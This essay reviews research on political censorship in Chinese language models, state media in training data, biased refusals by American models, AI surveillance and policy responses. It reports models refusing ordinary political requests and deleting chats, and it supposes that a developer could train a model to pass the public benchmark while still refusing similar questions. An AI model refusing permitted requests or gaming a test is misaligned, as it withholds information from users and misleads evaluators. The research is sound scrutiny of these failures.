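Pan and Xu compared Chinese and English prompts to test whether Chinese training data caused the refusals. If it did, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They generally did, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot explain the whole gap.

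This test cannot easily distinguish censored training data from deliberate restriction, because models carry knowledge across languages. A model that never learned about a protest from Chinese text may not be able to describe it in English either, while one trained on English text about it can often discuss it in Chinese. Gaps in the Chinese data could therefore affect answers in both languages and leave little difference between them. Deliberate restriction could produce the same result, since a company can also train a model to refuse in English, as the 2025 standard now calls for in services that support English.

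The two versions of a question also differ in wording. The Chinese question about the famine of 1959–61 uses the official name, the "three years of difficulty", while the English one calls it the "Great Chinese Famine". Another question refers to the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese and the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. If blunter wording leads to more refusals, the English wording would raise the English refusal rates and make the difference between the languages look smaller than it is.

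The refusals are better evidence of deliberate restriction. A model that lacks information usually gives a vague or false answer, so one that apologises and declines has probably been trained to do so or has a filter in front of it. The measure is imperfect because it also counts "I do not know" as a refusal. Pan and Xu could check how much this matters by counting those answers separately.

Chinese models might also respond differently because the companies that make them have less computing power or technical skill, or customers who want different things. Pan and Xu tested these explanations with the 30 less-sensitive questions. A weak model should do badly on these as well, but the refusal gap was much smaller. Response lengths were also similar, apart from GPT-4o's much longer ones, and DeepSeek's were longer than GPT-3.5's. This makes a general lack of skill an unlikely explanation.

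It does less to rule out market demand, since customers could be happy to read about Mao Zedong and still prefer a chatbot that avoids Tiananmen. It does even less to rule out training data as an explanation. Pan and Xu checked that the 30 topics were available on a censored search engine, so a model could easily have learned about them from Chinese websites. Both explanations predict fewer refusals on these topics.

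Timing provides some further evidence. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused 10% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for the later Chinese models. Non-Chinese models changed little over the period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and they note that its academic origins may explain its openness. The CAC had also published a draft of the rules in April 2023, so developers already knew roughly what the rules would require. Testing several versions of the same model from before and after August 2023 would have provided stronger evidence.

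Another way to hold training data roughly constant is to compare the same company's models in different settings. For *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (2024), Yu put political questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, and on the companies' own Chinese platforms. BaiChuan and Alibaba's Qianwen sometimes gave more pro-government answers on the Chinese platforms, which suggests that the companies added restrictions for users in China. DeepSeek's answers favored the government in both settings. The test was small, and some models' answers changed when Yu asked again.

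Other studies suggest that training data and the developer's choices both matter. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They found that how positively a model described the figures varied with the region it came from and the language of the prompt. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested.

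Censored training data and deliberate restriction also overlap more than the tests imply. When BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources during a CAC campaign, it censored its training data on purpose and under government pressure, which is delegated censorship as much as a refusal is. The real alternative to regulation as an explanation is that companies simply inherited omissions from the Chinese internet, but that would not easily explain a 60% refusal rate. Regulation is therefore very likely a major cause, though the study can't determine how much of the gap it accounts for. The Chinese models released after the rules took effect also differed greatly from each other, so companies seem to have some choice in how strictly they comply.

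### Limits and age of the study

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and compares models at particular times, so it does not establish that the rules caused the refusals. The other explanations may each account for part of the gap. They also used one wording per question. Calling Ai Weiwei an "artist" instead of a "pro-democracy activist", for example, might have produced fewer refusals.

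Another limit is that API responses may differ from what people see in consumer apps. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the topic and then erased the conversation. Companies can also suspend the accounts of people who keep asking forbidden questions. The study counts neither, so it may understate the censorship that users in China encounter.

The refusal rates support the same conclusion. Even if every refusal had been on the 115 more sensitive questions, DeepSeek would have refused only 46% of them and BaiChuan 76%. The national standard now sets a target of 95% for questions that a model should refuse. The gap may exist because the official questions are more provocative than Pan and Xu's, or because companies filter their apps more heavily than their APIs.

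Censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest this may be because of a nearby rock inscription praising Mao. A tourist would have no way of guessing this. When the model gives a confident but wrong answer instead of refusing, the user may not notice the censorship.

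Most of the tested models date from 2023, and the newest came out in early 2025, before the national standard took effect. The 60% refusal rate comes from an early BaiChuan model and is not an estimate for Chinese AI today. However, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen still avoids Tiananmen.

The 145 questions may stay useful for longer, because Pan and Xu published them in both languages as a benchmark for testing newer models. They recommend updating the list, which has no questions about the protests against COVID-19 lockdowns in November 2022. Because the questions are public, a developer could train a model to do well on them while it still refuses similar ones.

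## What the findings mean for AI governance

Xu's studies measure the effects of surveillance and censorship and do not propose a policy programme. He comes closest to AI policy at the end of his article with Pan, where they warn that foreign companies building on Chinese models could spread censorship without meaning to, and that people abroad who write to a model in Chinese may get biased answers. They don't call for bans, disclosure rules or export controls. Those proposals come from legislators, government agencies and advocacy groups, many of whom have other reasons to worry about Chinese AI.

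### Censorship that travels with a model

The warning about foreign companies matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on. A company can build one into a search tool or customer assistant without telling users where the model came from. Pan and Xu expect any omissions to do the most harm to people who know little about politics, because they are asking in order to learn. Well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to see how the model will respond.

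In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex's interview with Pan and the political scientist Margaret Roberts, Pan described an experience much like the Great Wall refusal. She asked DeepSeek for ticket prices and opening times for relatives who were visiting, and it deleted the whole chat when it got to Mao Zedong. She said nobody knows how common this is, either in chatbots or in products built on Chinese models.

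The deletion is weaker evidence that censorship spreads to other products. Pan attributes deletions like this to the application, the software around the model. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers does not get that software, but it does get whatever the developer trained into the weights.

Tests of products built on Chinese models are more informative. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still followed Chinese political lines. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the Communist Party's guidance of public opinion. The agency thinks Europeans could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives this way under the EU's current AI Act.

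Chinese companies' own chatbots also remain restricted. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders reports that it asked three leading ones about the life of Liu Xiaobo, and none gave any information about him. All these tests are consistent with Pan and Xu's results. But they used different questions, so they don't show whether Chinese models now refuse more or less often than in 2023.

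### Chinese models in American companies

American companies already use these models on a large scale. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that one of the models would take six months to replace, though it could replace most of them faster.

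These figures come from an investigation by two House committees, whose Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their report on 20 November 2026. Censorship was among the risks they cited when the investigation began, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). But the report's foreword is mostly about cybersecurity, commercial dependence and the copying of American models' capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of its origin.

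Few support calls are about Tiananmen, so a useful test of Qwen at Airbnb would use questions that customers ask, such as one from a guest in Taipei about the area's history. Running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees accept, but omissions in the model's weights remain.

### State media and American models

Chinese censorship can also affect models that American companies build. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang, Roberts and others examined how state-controlled media enters training data. Roberts presented the research in the ECPR lecture *How Government Control of Media Influences Large Language Models* (2026).

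Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. They then checked whether commercial models had been trained on such material. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%.

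To test whether news scripted by the Chinese state changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with little or no Chinese state media in its training data. After further training on 6,400 examples of this news, the model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy.

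The comparison is good evidence that training on state media can change a model, because the two versions differed only in the extra training. It is less useful for estimating the size of the effect in a commercial model, where state media is mixed with a huge amount of other text and the developer trains the model further afterwards.

The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they asked each one the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. Some of the gap could come from the sincere views of people who write in Chinese. However, an audit of 6,051 prompts about 37 countries found that where the press was less free, models tended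 to give more favourable answers about the country in its own language.

GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, but its Chinese answers usually favoured Beijing more than its English ones. A model that answers every question can still repeat the government's account, and a refusal rate does not measure this. Users may find this repetition harder to notice than a refusal, since they would have to ask the same question in two languages.

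American models also refuse some requests in ways that resemble censorship. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. Its researchers asked for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and five freer ones, including the United States and Japan. Although the researchers were in Australia, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries, compared with 14% for the others.

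Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer protesting against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, and one of its refusals included a statement that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

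Five attempts per leader is a small sample. If a model were equally likely to refuse for either leader, a split of five refusals to none would happen less than 1% of the time, but a split of three to none would happen about 17% of the time. The results for Claude and Llama are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences might be.

Osmonbekov notes that neither study shows Beijing deliberately manipulating these companies. The American models' refusals may come from caution about local law, since Gemini 3 Pro's refusals of requests about Thailand and Cambodia often cited laws against insulting the monarch. But a user who wants a flyer gets the same result whatever the reason.

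A rule based on a model's country of origin would miss all of this. It would restrict Qwen even for summarising support calls, but not an American model that repeats Chinese state media to a Chinese speaker in California. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* raises the same concern about emigrants. Its authors expect biased models to expose them to some of China's censorship even after they leave its censored internet.

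### AI used for surveillance

Xu's county study left open whether surveillance prevents protests. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied this more directly in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using Chinese data on unrest and government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local unrest led authorities to buy more of the technology and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also later innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the government.

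This finding supports Xu's assumption that surveillance can help a ruler contain protest. It doesn't test his two predictions, because unrest could fall without more preventive arrests or a slowdown in welfare. People might stay home because they expect a camera to recognise them. The finding also seems to conflict with the 2026 conference paper that found no reliable effect of camera density on protests. The results may differ because cameras do little until software can identify the people in the footage.

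Language models may extend this kind of surveillance to text. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese authorities use these models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. A model that can process every post in a county could reduce what Xu calls the vertical information problem, because the police would no longer have to choose which posts to read.

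Roberts told Truex that this might work badly because, as Eddie Yang has argued, censorship and self-censorship remove the examples an AI system needs to learn what dissent looks like. When people in a crisis write things they had kept to themselves, the system may fail to recognise them as dissent. Xu has a similar worry that preventive arrests teach citizens to hide, but in Yang's argument hiding also makes the software less accurate. Pan added that language models produce a great deal of new text, so sorting through everything could become harder even as the tools improve.

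In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos accepts that digital surveillance can identify opponents but doubts that AI can deliver large-scale predictive control. Xu's theory can still hold if that criticism is right, because it only requires arrests to be accurate enough to cost less than welfare.

Public opposition may not stop governments from expanding these systems, especially in an emergency. Xu and his co-authors found that China's COVID-19 lockdowns reduced trust in the government, but that the effect depended on how pervasive COVID surveillance was. They suggest that people may accept surveillance and coercion more readily when unsure how much danger they are in. This is an argument for deciding in advance when emergency surveillance should end, though they don't propose such a rule.

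### Comparing the policy options

The House report makes 12 recommendations. They include testing Chinese models systematically, creating an "AI bill of materials" and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Published tests fit the research best because they measure how a model behaves, regardless of where it was made. But testing only Chinese models would miss what the *Nature* study and the Oversight Board found. A good test would include American models, use several languages and score slanted answers as well as refusals.

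Testing models for political slant is difficult because somebody has to decide which answers are slanted. China already requires companies to test their models' political answers, and a democratic government that required models to pass its own political test before release would be copying part of that system. It seems safer for independent researchers to publish the questions and results and let buyers draw their own conclusions.

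A bill of materials would list the components of an AI product, including the model it is built on. This would help identify models that have been renamed or whose downloads leave little financial trace. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. But customers would still not know which answers to distrust. To address the training-data problem, companies would also have to disclose the data they train their models on, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private.

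Procurement limits have the advantage of letting a government refuse to use a model for its own work without deciding what everyone else may use. A model that omits political facts is a bad choice for an agency that writes about China. In their letter to DoorDash, the chairs called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses alongside stronger American alternatives, according to Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*.

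The main argument against wider limits is cost. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn of higher prices. The outlet is state-run and has an obvious interest in making this case, but the chairs concede that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has been considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Better American models would reduce the cost of switching, but they could still have been trained on Chinese state media.

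Export controls on surveillance tools address the harm that Xu's county study measured. If better information leads rulers to arrest more critics, selling them surveillance tools contributes to those arrests. Chinese AI surveillance exports go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which are more likely to buy during unrest, according to a report quoted in USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*. Controls that take effect only after a crackdown starts could therefore come too late.

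Export controls by democracies would do little to limit China's own surveillance, since Chinese companies can supply the technology. The United States Institute of Peace points out that firms based in democracies also sell repressive tools to autocrats, so controls could still matter elsewhere. The same products can help police solve crimes, so a total ban would also block legitimate uses, and regulators would need to consider who the buyer is.

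It is also hard to define what to control. A rule written for facial recognition, for example, would not have covered the databases and ID scanners in the first phase of the Golden Shield Project.
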